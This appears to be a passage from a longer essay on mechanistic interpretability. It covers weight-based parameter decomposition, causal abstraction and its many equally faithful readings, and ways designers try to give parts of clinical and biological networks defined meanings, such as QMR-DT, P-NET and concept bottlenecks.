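A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, learns to predict a layer's output from its input using sparse features. It replaces the layer's computation with a different one, whereas a weight part is a piece of the original network. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the same four layers with transcoders and with weight parts. For the same number of active features or parts, the weight parts raised the loss less than the transcoders did, under each of three ways of counting.

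That comparison favours the weight parts, because they were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate single layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, the weight parts no longer had a clear advantage. When each layer received the original model's activations, one set of these transcoders raised the loss by only 0.23, against 0.42 for the weight parts. When the layers instead received activations that earlier transcoders had altered, transcoders trained on the final output raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5. The weight parts raised it by between about 0.32 and 0.42 under every condition. The transcoders had evidently adapted to their training conditions, which makes them a less reliable guide to what the original layers do.

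Weight parts also avoid one of the problems with sparse autoencoders. The number of features in a transcoder grew roughly in step with the size of its dictionary. But when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available weight parts from half the original number to four times as many, the method kept using between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting every part that was active at least once in a million tokens. The decomposition therefore seems to have a natural size, at least for this model.

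### Labels for weights

To label each part, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, up to 30 passages in which the part mattered, along with statistics on the words that occurred there and the words the model being studied predicted next. Gemini returned a label of about eight words. One part mattered on the word "it", another on forms of "to be", and another on conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Some labels were poor. For example, the labels for two parts omitted that they mostly responded to the position just after the start of a text.

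The parts were tested separately from their labels. A language model saw several passages in which a part mattered and one in which it didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The weight parts did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided the test ignored causal importances below 0.1. This shows that the passages have something in common, but not that the label describes it correctly.

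The result may not carry over to larger models. Cao and colleagues ran the adversarial method on one weight matrix of Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters, and the parts scored 0.20, no better than guessing. Their own method scored 0.62. It ties each weight part to a feature of the activations and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final output. They tested only one matrix in each of three models and ran the adversarial method themselves, so better settings might have improved its score. But their explanation is plausible, and it fits the 2×2 example, in which the weights alone did not determine the split and the records helped to determine it.

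### How the model predicts "her"

Given the words "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the parts responsible, keeping only those that the prediction needed under adversarial removal. They were left with 150 parts, and traced the two strongest pathways among them:

- One pathway carries information about femaleness from "princess" to the position of "lost". Removing a single part near its end changes the model's top prediction to "his".
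- The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely as the next word.

Without the adversarial test, six parts are enough to produce "her" on their own. They lie almost exactly on the same two pathways and give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model does. They even produce "her" after "The lady lost". But as an explanation, the six parts are badly incomplete. An adversary that can switch other parts back on reduces the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005, compared with 0.443 for the set of 150. Many of the remaining 144 parts presumably suppress other predictions, so a list of parts that favour "her" leaves them out.

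The individual parts are also less specific than the pathways. One part on the femaleness pathway responds to women's names and passages about women, but also to a range of other contexts, many of them scientific. The search found no similarly specific pathway for maleness on the corresponding prompt about a prince. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts "his" unless something contradicts it. If so, the model marks a person as male mostly by the absence of the signal for female.

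Even the 150 parts are not a full explanation. The graph connecting them records how strongly one part influenced another on this prompt, but nobody could compute the model's output from it. Bushnaq and colleagues did not try to understand the whole graph.

### Rewriting a part by hand

Someone who correctly understands what a part reads and writes should be able to change the network deliberately. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part that matters on the opening characters of emoticons, such as the colon in a smiley, but rarely on the same characters elsewhere. They kept v and replaced u with the direction that raises the probability of the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

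For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained small adjustments to the same weight matrix, using a standard technique called LoRA. Adjustments trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. Adjustments trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the manual edit did. They acknowledge that they picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated parts, so the edit shows that the approach can work but doesn't show how often it will.

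In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) made a more demanding edit to a 12-layer model. Python programmers usually import the library numpy as "np" and pandas as "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed only the weights involved in these two completions, then swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts, with some rescaling. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", and its predictions on most other text barely changed. The decomposition wasn't trained to find parts that survive such a swap, so the success is good evidence that u and v do separate jobs. However, they tried only these two pairs, and short memorised phrases are an easy case.

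### Decomposing the same model again

Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with different random seeds. For each part in one run they found the most similar part in another, and averaged the cosines:

| What they compared | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|
| Write directions (u) | 0.48 |
| Read directions (v) | 0.52 |
| Whole rank-one parts | 0.28 |
| Per-layer transcoders, usual training | 0.81 |
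| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The figure for whole parts is lower because the cosine between two rank-one tables is the cosine between their u's multiplied by the cosine between their v's. Two parts that agree moderately well on both therefore agree poorly overall. Untrained decompositions scored much lower on all of these measures, with 0.13 for both u and v and 0.01 for whole parts. Training finds some of the same structure each time, but a label attached to one rank-one part often won't transfer to the next run.

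Narrower decompositions may vary less between seeds. When Vigouroux and Sharkey repeated their decomposition on the four-layer model for the numpy and pandas phrases alone, the read directions were highly similar across two seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that there has to be one correct decomposition, and suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally faithful ones. If so, a trained network may not have a unique explanation.

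### A part's job and its referent

These experiments examine a part's function within the network, including what it reads, what it writes, and how the output changes when someone removes or edits it. A referent would be something outside the network. The number that a part reads from a patient's activations may have a referent, as any other direction can. The part itself, like a single weight, could stand at most for something general, such as a rule connecting what it reads with what it writes.

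A part's job can be narrower than the fact it seems to store. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one of which was "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". They found a part that was active only on "Woods", and suppressing it made the model much less likely to predict "golf". But the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf. Woods plays golf whichever way one asks, so it would be misleading to say that the part stands for that fact. It performs a step from the name to the sport. (A defender could reply that the network stores the fact twice, once for each direction.)

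Whether a response counts as an error also depends on what the weights refer to. In the four-layer model, two parts work together to direct attention from a verb such as "is" back to the word "it". Bushnaq and colleagues call this pair an overzealous detector for phrases like "it is", because it often responds when the two words belong to different sentences. Those responses are mistakes if the pair stands for the phrase, but correct if it stands for a verb that comes somewhere after an "it". The weights are the same either way, and a complete description of what the pair does includes these responses without settling whether they are errors.

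Cao and colleagues come closer to giving parts a meaning, because they tie each one to a feature of the activations. They also check whether the feature a part most affects appears to mean the same thing as the part. A part that passes has a coherent role, but what it refers to is only as certain as what the feature refers to.

Bushnaq and colleagues regard parts that meet all four demands as strong candidates for a network's true mechanisms, but they add in a footnote that one would first have to accept, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy ones. Researchers know a toy network's mechanisms in advance and can check the parts against them, which they can't do for a trained language model or a clinical model.

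No published work appears to apply parameter decomposition to a model trained on patient records. FlatASCEND is small enough for the method, with only about half as many parameters as Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. Earlier clinical researchers read meanings from a network's first layer, where each weight belongs to a known input. The survey *Deep EHR* (2017) describes an autoencoder by Lasko and colleagues whose first-layer features responded to stretches where a patient's measurements rose or fell. It is clear what such a feature detects, but a rising value could reflect a worsening disease or the end of a treatment.

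Successfully decomposing FlatASCEND would leave the same gap. Suppose researchers traced its misleading insulin effect to a part that reads insulin and writes towards higher glucose, and confirmed what the part does by removing it. The part would be wrong if it stands for what insulin does in the body but right if it stands for which patients receive insulin, and u and v are the same in both cases.

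## Whether a trained network has one correct reading

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a single network may have many equally faithful decompositions. With their method, as with sparse autoencoders, researchers first identify parts and then look for their meanings. Researchers can instead start with a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its answer and test whether the network works that way. They can then count how many hypotheses pass the same test on the same network and records.

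### Causal abstraction

The hypothesis in a causal abstraction test consists of a short algorithm with named intermediate variables and a map from the network's internal states to the values of those variables. The algorithm abstracts the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as making the corresponding change in the network. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as an account of what it means for any system, including a brain, to implement an algorithm.

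Researchers usually make these changes by interchange intervention. They run the network on one input, the base, and replace part of its internal state with the state that a second input, the source, produces at the same point. They then make the matching replacement in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the proportion of swaps for which the outputs agree.

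A hand-built network, network C, is small enough to test completely. Suppose patients have two rapid tests for the same infection, and the network should flag those whose results conflict. This is the logical function XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With x₁ and x₂ equal to 1 for positive results, the network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), z = 3h₁ − 4h₂

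and flags the patient if z is above 0.5.

| Positive results | h₁ | h₂ | Score z | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| one | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| two | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | no |

An obvious algorithm for this task has two intermediate variables, "at least one result is positive" and "both results are positive". It flags the patient if the first is true and the second is false. There are two ways to place it in network C that fit every possible record:

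- **Reading 1:** h₁ above 0.5 means at least one positive result, and h₂ above 1 means two.
- **Reading 2:** h₁ above 1.5 means two positive results, and h₂ above 0.25 means at least one.

Swapping a node's value between patients can distinguish the two readings. Suppose the base patient has one positive result and the source patient has two. Copying h₁ = 2 from the source into the base patient's run, with h₂ left at 0.5, gives a score of 6 − 2 = 4, so the network still flags the base patient. In reading 1, "at least one positive" was true for both patients, so the algorithm still flags the base patient too. In reading 2, the swap makes "both positive" true, so the algorithm, unlike the network, stops flagging the patient.

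The four possible records give 16 pairs of base and source. Reading 1 matches the network on all 16 swaps of h₁ and all 16 swaps of h₂, so its IIA is 100%. For h₁, reading 2 matches the network on only 6 of the 16 pairs, an IIA of 37.5%. In those 6 pairs, both patients have the same number of positive results, so the swap changes nothing.

Another algorithm also gets a perfect score. It counts the positive results and flags the patient if the count is one. If the count corresponds to h₁ and h₂ together, swapping both units gives the source patient's output, as the algorithm requires. *Combining Causal Models* notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to test. If one requires single-unit swaps, reading 1 has the advantage, because the counting algorithm makes no prediction about those swaps. One could also say that the two are compatible, and that counting is a coarser description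 of what network C does.

### Enumerating the readings of small networks

Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that really conflict. They call two explanations incompatible if they propose different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, as readings 1 and 2 do. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is small enough that they could list all or nearly all of the candidate explanations.

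The researchers first looked for circuits, which are subsets of the network's units and connections. A circuit has zero error if it gives the same outputs as the full network with the rest of the network deleted. They found 85 circuits with zero error. They then tried to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations.

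Swapping states did not single out one explanation either. Méloux and colleagues tested just two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

One circuit in a second XOR network has 24 interpretations. In 12 of them, the first hidden unit computes "the inputs are not both 1", and in the other 12 it computes "neither input is 1". The difference comes from where one divides the unit's activations, as it does for h₁ in network C. The two groups disagree about ordinary inputs, since only the first statement is true when exactly one input is 1.

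Other differences among the 24 interpretations are less serious. For example, some differ only in whether a later unit computes "not both, or neither" or simply "not both". These descriptions agree for every possible input, because if neither input is 1, then they are not both 1. A critic could reasonably count such interpretations as one, which would lower the total, but the disagreement about the first unit would remain.

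Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks on various logic gates, with between two and five units in each hidden layer. They left networks with no valid explanation out of these medians:

| | Two units per layer | Five units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit interpretations (median) | 38 | 910,000 |
| Placements with perfect IIA (median) | 8 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one placement with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are underestimates because the search skipped the larger circuits.

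Many clinical networks predict several outcomes at once, which could matter. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell, although the fall stopped being statistically significant after four gates. They also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers. They acknowledge that large transformers might not have this problem, but argue that anyone who believes this needs to show why it would disappear.

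### Maps that can fit anything

In these experiments, each variable had to correspond to a group of units. Trained networks often encode a variable along directions in activation space instead, so researchers usually let the map transform the activations before matching them to variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the answers. No grouping of the network's units fitted this algorithm, but rotating a layer's activations was enough to produce a fit.

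With more flexible maps, researchers can find steps that a system never takes. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit with two intermediate variables. D₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and D₂ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four objects. Nothing in the circuit checks the second pair separately. A map can still compute that check from D₁ and the final answer, because the second pair matches exactly when D₁ equals D₂. With this map, the circuit implements the algorithm that checks both pairs.

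Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove how far this can go. If the map can be any reversible function of each layer's activations, every algorithm for a task abstracts every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sequences of tokens are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
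- Every layer has some activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the correct output for every input.

Because the activations identify the input, the map in the proof can look up the value that any variable of the algorithm would have for that input, store it in one coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the spare coordinates. After a swap, the map converts the new coordinates into activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

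Network C doesn't meet the second assumption, because its hidden units take the same values whichever of the two tests is positive. This means no map can recover the variable "only the first test is positive" from its hidden layer. Discarding information therefore rules out some readings of a network. This is less useful for ruling out readings of transformers. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly keeps different inputs distinct.

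Sutter and colleagues also tested whether flexible maps can be learned in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, the intermediate variables seemed harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones when the maps were linear. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence of where the network keeps these variables disappeared. Non-linear maps even reached an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights. For one algorithm, which begins by copying the first object, the IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps.

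Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then chooses one. Only the two largest models learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with untrained models of every size. An untrained model can't have learned to solve the task, so the solution must have come from the map.

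However, the IIA was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. Testing on new inputs is a useful check, because a map that has memorised particular inputs should fail. But the new inputs have to differ enough from the training data to show whether a map has memorised it, since the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names.

### Restricting the maps

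The most direct response is to allow only linear maps. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps came close to perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's progress on the task. The restriction assumes that networks represent variables linearly. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained language model represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear. Without such a reason, the restriction assumes part of what the test is meant to establish.

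Linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use. Suppose network C has a third unit, like the one in the earlier probe example, that records sex (h₃ = 1 for women and 0 for men) but has a weight of 0 in the score. A rotation of the activations can make one coordinate follow h₁ + h₃ and another follow h₁ − h₃. The base patient is a man and the source is a woman, both with two negative results. Swapping only the first coordinate makes the sum 1 and leaves the difference at 0, so h₁ and h₃ both become 0.5. The score rises from 0 to 1.5 and the network flags the man. The experiment seems to show that sex affects the decision, but only because the rotation mixed h₃, which doesn't affect the score, with h₁, which does.

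In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) call the result of such a pairing a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce parasite features whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter assumptions. In one experiment, they trained a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether a language model preferred a singular or plural verb, although English verbs don't agree with their subjects in gender.

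A more worrying case involves a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. A benchmark for interpretability methods proposed that Llama 3.1 8B might add numbers as people do, carrying a one from the units to the tens when adding 27 and 64. Rotations failed to find the carry, but a slightly more flexible linear map found it. Sutter and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had used, and the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% after removing two random dimensions. The model might have compensated for the loss, but the result is strong evidence that it doesn't rely on those dimensions to add.

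They also found that in the parasitic cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, while for subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the two directions could line up. Restricting the maps therefore avoids the worst case, in which every algorithm passes, and further checks like this one can expose some false positives. But restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a single reading, since Méloux and colleagues found their 159 placements without allowing any rotation.

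### Simplicity and other tie-breakers

If several explanations pass the same test, one might choose the simplest. After two research teams published apparently valid but inconsistent accounts of the same model, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) examined how to choose between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, they borrow criteria from the philosophy of science, which they call explanatory virtues and regard as signs that an explanation is true.

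Simplicity is one of these virtues, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of it, which may rank explanations differently: the number of entities in the explanation, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. In network C, counting the positive results needs only one intermediate variable, whereas reading 1 needs two. But reading 1 uses only elementary logic, so it could still have the shorter description in a language without addition. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node justifies rejecting a completely different account.

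Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value explanations that are hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity, which they define as the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. This counts against explanations with arbitrary details. But the definition only compares an explanation with slightly edited versions of itself, so two very different explanations can both be hard to vary.

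Fruitfulness, or an explanation's success on data that were not available when it was devised, seems the most useful tie-breaker. It would count against the maps that failed on new names. But it cannot separate two explanations that make the same predictions about every new case.

A preference for simplicity also affects whether a network can be wrong. Suppose a network flags conflicting results correctly except in patients over 90, whose second test it treats as negative. An algorithm with that exception built in matches the network perfectly, and under that algorithm the network doesn't misrepresent any patient's results. We can say that it misrepresents the older patients' results only if we prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it fits less well. Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation seems to depend on such choices. They suggest that the simpler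 algorithm may predict better in general, or that a larger system may treat the network's response as an error and correct it.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

Researchers could also require an explanation to pass several different tests. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework modelled on cognitive neuroscience, in which researchers explain a system at several levels and try to refute each explanation. The hypothesis about the carry in Llama shows the benefit, since it passed the swap test but failed when the researchers removed the dimensions.

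This approach assumes that a wrong explanation will eventually fail a test that the right one passes. It is probably the best practical advice for clinical models, where a single successful swap could easily mislead. It can greatly reduce the number of candidate explanations, but it may leave more than one.

### An explanation already inside the network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a stronger position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network that generalises to new data must have learned some of that data's structure, and that this structure amounts to an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour, which researchers can extract instead of inventing one that merely fits. They call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation and argue that it is unique.

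On this view, a faithful explanation must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. If every network has a unique ur-explanation, there is one correct reading by definition, and the many candidates that Méloux and colleagues found show only that current tests are too weak to identify it.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as a match. Reading 1 has a variable that is true or false, whereas h₁ can be 0, 1 or 2, so comparing them requires a map, and choosing the map was the original problem. Requiring an exact match would avoid this problem, but the explanation would then be little more than the network's own arithmetic, which is unique but hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi openly rely here on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, a conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn.

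### Accepting several explanations

Some researchers think a unique explanation is unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues set out the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

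The pragmatic view assumes that the purpose of explanation is prediction and control, and it does not try to show that only one reading is correct. That may be fine for many clinical purposes. An engineer who wants network C to stop flagging certain patients can work with either reading 1 or the count. But someone who wants to know what h₁ stands for gets two answers, and a pragmatist has no further fact to use in choosing between them.

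Even if the network implemented only one algorithm, part of that question would remain open. Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, and that the intermediate variables get their meanings from their roles between the inputs and outputs. In network C, we could rename the variable "both results are positive" to "the patient is infected", and every swap would still give the same result.

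## Whether designers can specify what the parts refer to

Renaming a variable in network C changes nothing because the network existed before the names did. Designers can also choose the meanings first and then build or train a network to fit them. Medical researchers did this well before deep learning, and one early diagnostic network has a definition for every number in it.

### QMR-DT

The network is the decision-theoretic version of Quick Medical Reference, or QMR-DT. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 2011) describes a top layer with a node for each of about 600 diseases and a bottom layer with a node for each of about 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results. Each disease or finding is either present or absent in a patient. Arrows run from each disease to the findings it can cause, which average 70 per disease according to *Recognition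 Networks for Approximate Inference in BN20 Networks* (2013).

The number q on an arrow is the probability that the disease, if present, would produce the finding by itself. Each finding also has a "leak", q₀, which is the probability that something outside the network produces it. The network combines these numbers by a rule called the noisy-OR. A finding is absent only if every possible cause fails to produce it, and the causes fail independently of each other:

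P(finding absent) = (1 − q₀)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

The product has one factor for the leak and one for each disease the patient has. Suppose that chest pain has a leak of 0.02, and that q is 0.8 for a heart attack and 0.3 for pneumonia. For a patient with both diseases, the probability of no chest pain is 0.98 × 0.2 × 0.7, or about 0.14, so the probability of chest pain is about 0.86.

Diagnosis runs the calculation backwards, from symptom to disease. If 1% of patients have a heart attack and 2% have pneumonia, independently, a patient with chest pain has a 24% chance of a heart attack. If the doctor then confirms pneumonia, the chance falls to 2.7%, because the pneumonia may account for the pain.

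The designers took the links between diseases and findings from the disease profiles of INTERNIST-1, an earlier expert system. *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (2013) adds that they took the disease frequencies from data on about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. No training later adjusted these numbers to improve a prediction, so each one kept its definition.

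A number with a definition can also be wrong. If pneumonia causes chest pain in half of the people who have it, 0.3 is an error, and a study of pneumonia patients could reveal it. No such study could show that the weight 3 in network A is wrong, because replacing it with 0.3 works equally well if the incoming weight is larger.

But defining the parts doesn't make the network accurate. QMR-DT treats diseases as independent, although sepsis often causes kidney injury. *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (2013) describes the further assumption that diseases act independently in causing a finding.

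The data that people enter may not fit the definitions either. *Recognition Networks* estimates that a fully examined patient drawn from the model would have at least ten times as many absent findings as present ones, whereas published test cases list similar numbers of each. Doctors evidently report a much larger share of the findings that are present. A finding missing from a case description may therefore be absent from the patient, or nobody may have mentioned it. (A later network of the same type, which *Variational hybridization and transformation for large inaccurate noisy-or networks* (2016) describes, was meant to cover about 40,000 conditions for a medical messaging service, where users would presumably be even more selective.)

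### The Table 2 fallacy

In a regression, every coefficient belongs to a named input, but what it measures depends on which other inputs are in the model. Suppose high blood pressure adds 10 percentage points to the risk of a stroke. Obesity adds 4 points directly and also raises the chance of high blood pressure from 20% to 50%.

A regression on obesity and blood pressure gives obesity a coefficient of 4. A regression on obesity alone gives it 7, because the extra cases of high blood pressure among obese people add 3 points on average. Both coefficients are correct, but 4 is the difference between obese and non-obese people with the same blood pressure, while 7 is the difference when blood pressure is allowed to vary.

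Readers tend to treat all the coefficients in a table as the same kind of effect. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the Table 2 fallacy in 2013, because medical papers often list a model's coefficients in their second table. Here the table would show 4 for obesity and 10 for high blood pressure. The 10 is the full effect of high blood pressure, but the 4 leaves out the harm obesity does by raising blood pressure.

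People can make the same mistake with neural networks whose parts are labelled. In *Development and validation of an interpretable neural network*, Lee, Samad and colleagues (2021) used 59,985 surgical records to predict deaths in hospital after surgery. They gave each input its own small network and added up the outputs, so a graph could show how much each input contributed to the predicted risk. A low minimum diastolic blood pressure raised that risk, but a low average diastolic pressure reduced it.

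One possible explanation is that, among patients with the same minimum, a higher average means a deeper fall from the usual level. Lee and colleagues warn that a contribution may not represent a physiological process and that changing the input may not reduce a patient's risk. The heading "average diastolic pressure" correctly names the input, but the small network that processes it doesn't measure what low pressure does to a patient.

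### Naming, matching and restricting

Hidden units, unlike inputs, have no column headings, and choosing the inputs carefully doesn't supply them. In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) had clinicians select the laboratory tests relevant to asthma, but still classed their neural network as a black box because its weights are hard to relate to specific concepts.

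A designer who wants unit h₂ in network A to stand for a high troponin result could do three different things:

- **Name it.** The designer writes "high troponin result" beside h₂ in the documentation, or chooses its connections with that meaning in mind.
- **Train it to match a label.** The designer adds a term to the loss that grows when h₂ differs from the recorded result.
- **Restrict its use.** The designer makes sure that the rest of the network responds to h₂ only as an answer to the question of whether the result was high.

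A network can satisfy any one of these without the others.

### Networks wired after biology

The most ambitious naming schemes come from genomics, where researchers have copied a network's connections from biological databases. DCell, which Jianzhu Ma and colleagues published in 2018, predicts how well yeast cells grow when some of their genes are missing. It has a group of units for each of 2,526 components and processes of the cell, and the groups are connected according to the database's hierarchy. P-NET, which Haitham Elmarakeby and colleagues published in 2021, uses the genetic changes in a prostate tumour to predict whether the cancer has spread. Each gene's unit connects only to units for the pathways that contain that gene.

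These wiring rules limit what a unit can represent, which a written label doesn't do. A unit named "DNA repair" can't receive information directly from genes outside that pathway. But the training objective compares predictions with cell growth or the spread of cancer, and doesn't measure DNA repair activity. The unit can therefore compute any function of its genes that improves the prediction, and a high value could mean that the pathway is active or that it is damaged.

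Wolfgang Esser-Skala and Nikolaus Fortelny tested P-NET in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023). The importance scores of individual nodes varied between training runs. The scores were also susceptible to biases in the biological knowledge used to wire the network. For example, a heavily studied gene may have more recorded connections than an equally important but less-studied one. Esser-Skala and Fortelny propose methods to control both problems.

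Their result is a serious problem for anyone who ranks pathways by importance after a single training run, but it is weaker evidence about what the nodes represent. A node could represent DNA repair in every run but matter more to the prediction in some runs than in others. Checking this would require comparing the node's values with measured DNA repair.

### Vectors tied to a hierarchy of codes

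Diagnosis codes in health records are arranged in hierarchies. A heart attack, for instance, falls under ischaemic heart disease, which falls under diseases of the circulation. GRAM, a model that Edward Choi and colleagues published in 2017, uses such a hierarchy to build the vector, or list of numbers, that represents each code inside the network.

Every code and every category has a basic vector e, which training adjusts. The network then represents a code by a weighted average of its own basic vector and those of the categories above it:

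g = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + α₃e₃ + …

The network also learns the weights α, which are positive and add up to 1. The representation of a common diagnosis can rely mostly on the diagnosis's own vector. A rare diagnosis has too few patients for that, so its representation can use more of its category's vector. A rare heart disease then starts out with a representation similar to those of other heart diseases.

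This ties each whole vector to a code, and so to an entry in the record. The hierarchy also tends to give codes in the same category similar vectors. However, it assigns no meaning to the individual numbers in a vector, or to the hidden units that later process the vectors. A committee decides the hierarchy, and it may group diseases by organ even when their causes are quite different.

### Heart volumes without millilitres

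A recent ultrasound model shows how badly a name can fail without a label to match. Han and Kim (2026), in *Loss Invariance Determines What Concept Layers Encode*, trained a network to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. They routed every prediction through two quantities, named as the volume of the full chamber and the volume after it contracts. A fixed formula then gave the result:

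ejection fraction = 100 × (full volume − contracted volume) / full volume

They first trained the network on ejection fractions alone. Its average error was 6.9 percentage points, about the same as the 7.1 of a network without the volumes. But on the 1,276 test videos, the supposed volumes of the full heart all lay between 1.6 and 2.0 millilitres, while the real ones averaged about 92. Both predicted volumes had a standard deviation of 0.1 millilitres, compared with 35.7 and 45.7 for the real volumes.

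This happens because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two volumes. A heart whose volume falls from 120 to 48 millilitres has an ejection fraction of 60%, and so does one whose volume falls from 1.2 to 0.48. Multiplying both volumes by the same number never changes the loss, so training does not favour the correct scale. ReLU units have the same freedom of scale. The network could use the two quantities only as volumes in the formula, but they still weren't volumes in millilitres.

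Adding the real volumes to the training objective reduced the average error in the full heart's volume from 89.8 to 25.8 millilitres, but raised the error in the ejection fraction by 0.4 points. The predicted volumes of the full heart still varied only half as much as the real ones.

Han and Kim had earlier tried a different training term that compared the predicted ratio of the two volumes with the true ratio. The term repeated what the loss already contained, although it looked successful, because the ratio is 1 minus the ejection fraction (as a decimal). A designer therefore has to check whether a training term can distinguish the intended meaning from other possible meanings.

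### Concept bottlenecks

Han and Kim's network is a concept bottleneck model, a design that Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied systematically. One part of the network, g, computes a value for each of several named concepts from the input x. A second part, f, makes the prediction from those values alone. During training, each patient comes with the correct outcome y and the correct concept values c₁, c₂, …, and the joint version minimises

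L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [L₁(g₁(x), c₁) + L₂(g₂(x), c₂) + …]

The first term penalises wrong predictions. The others penalise wrong concept values and are weighted by λ, so at λ = 0 training does not penalise the concept units for differing from their labels.

In network A, one training step gave the unit for a high troponin result a weight of about 0.08 from the ordering of the test. A concept term would push this weight back down, because h₂ would now be 0.08 instead of 0 for every patient with an ordered test and a normal result.

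There are two other ways to train a bottleneck. Sequential training first fits g to the concept labels, then trains f on g's outputs. Independent training trains f on the true concept labels instead, so f doesn't receive g's mistakes until someone uses the finished model.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on knee X-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The joint version predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than an ordinary network, with an error of 0.418 against 0.441. Its concept values had an average error of 0.543, compared with 0.680 for linear probes fitted to the ordinary network. Training the units to match labels therefore worked better here than probing for the same concepts afterwards. The task suited the method, though, because radiologists grade knees using these same concepts.

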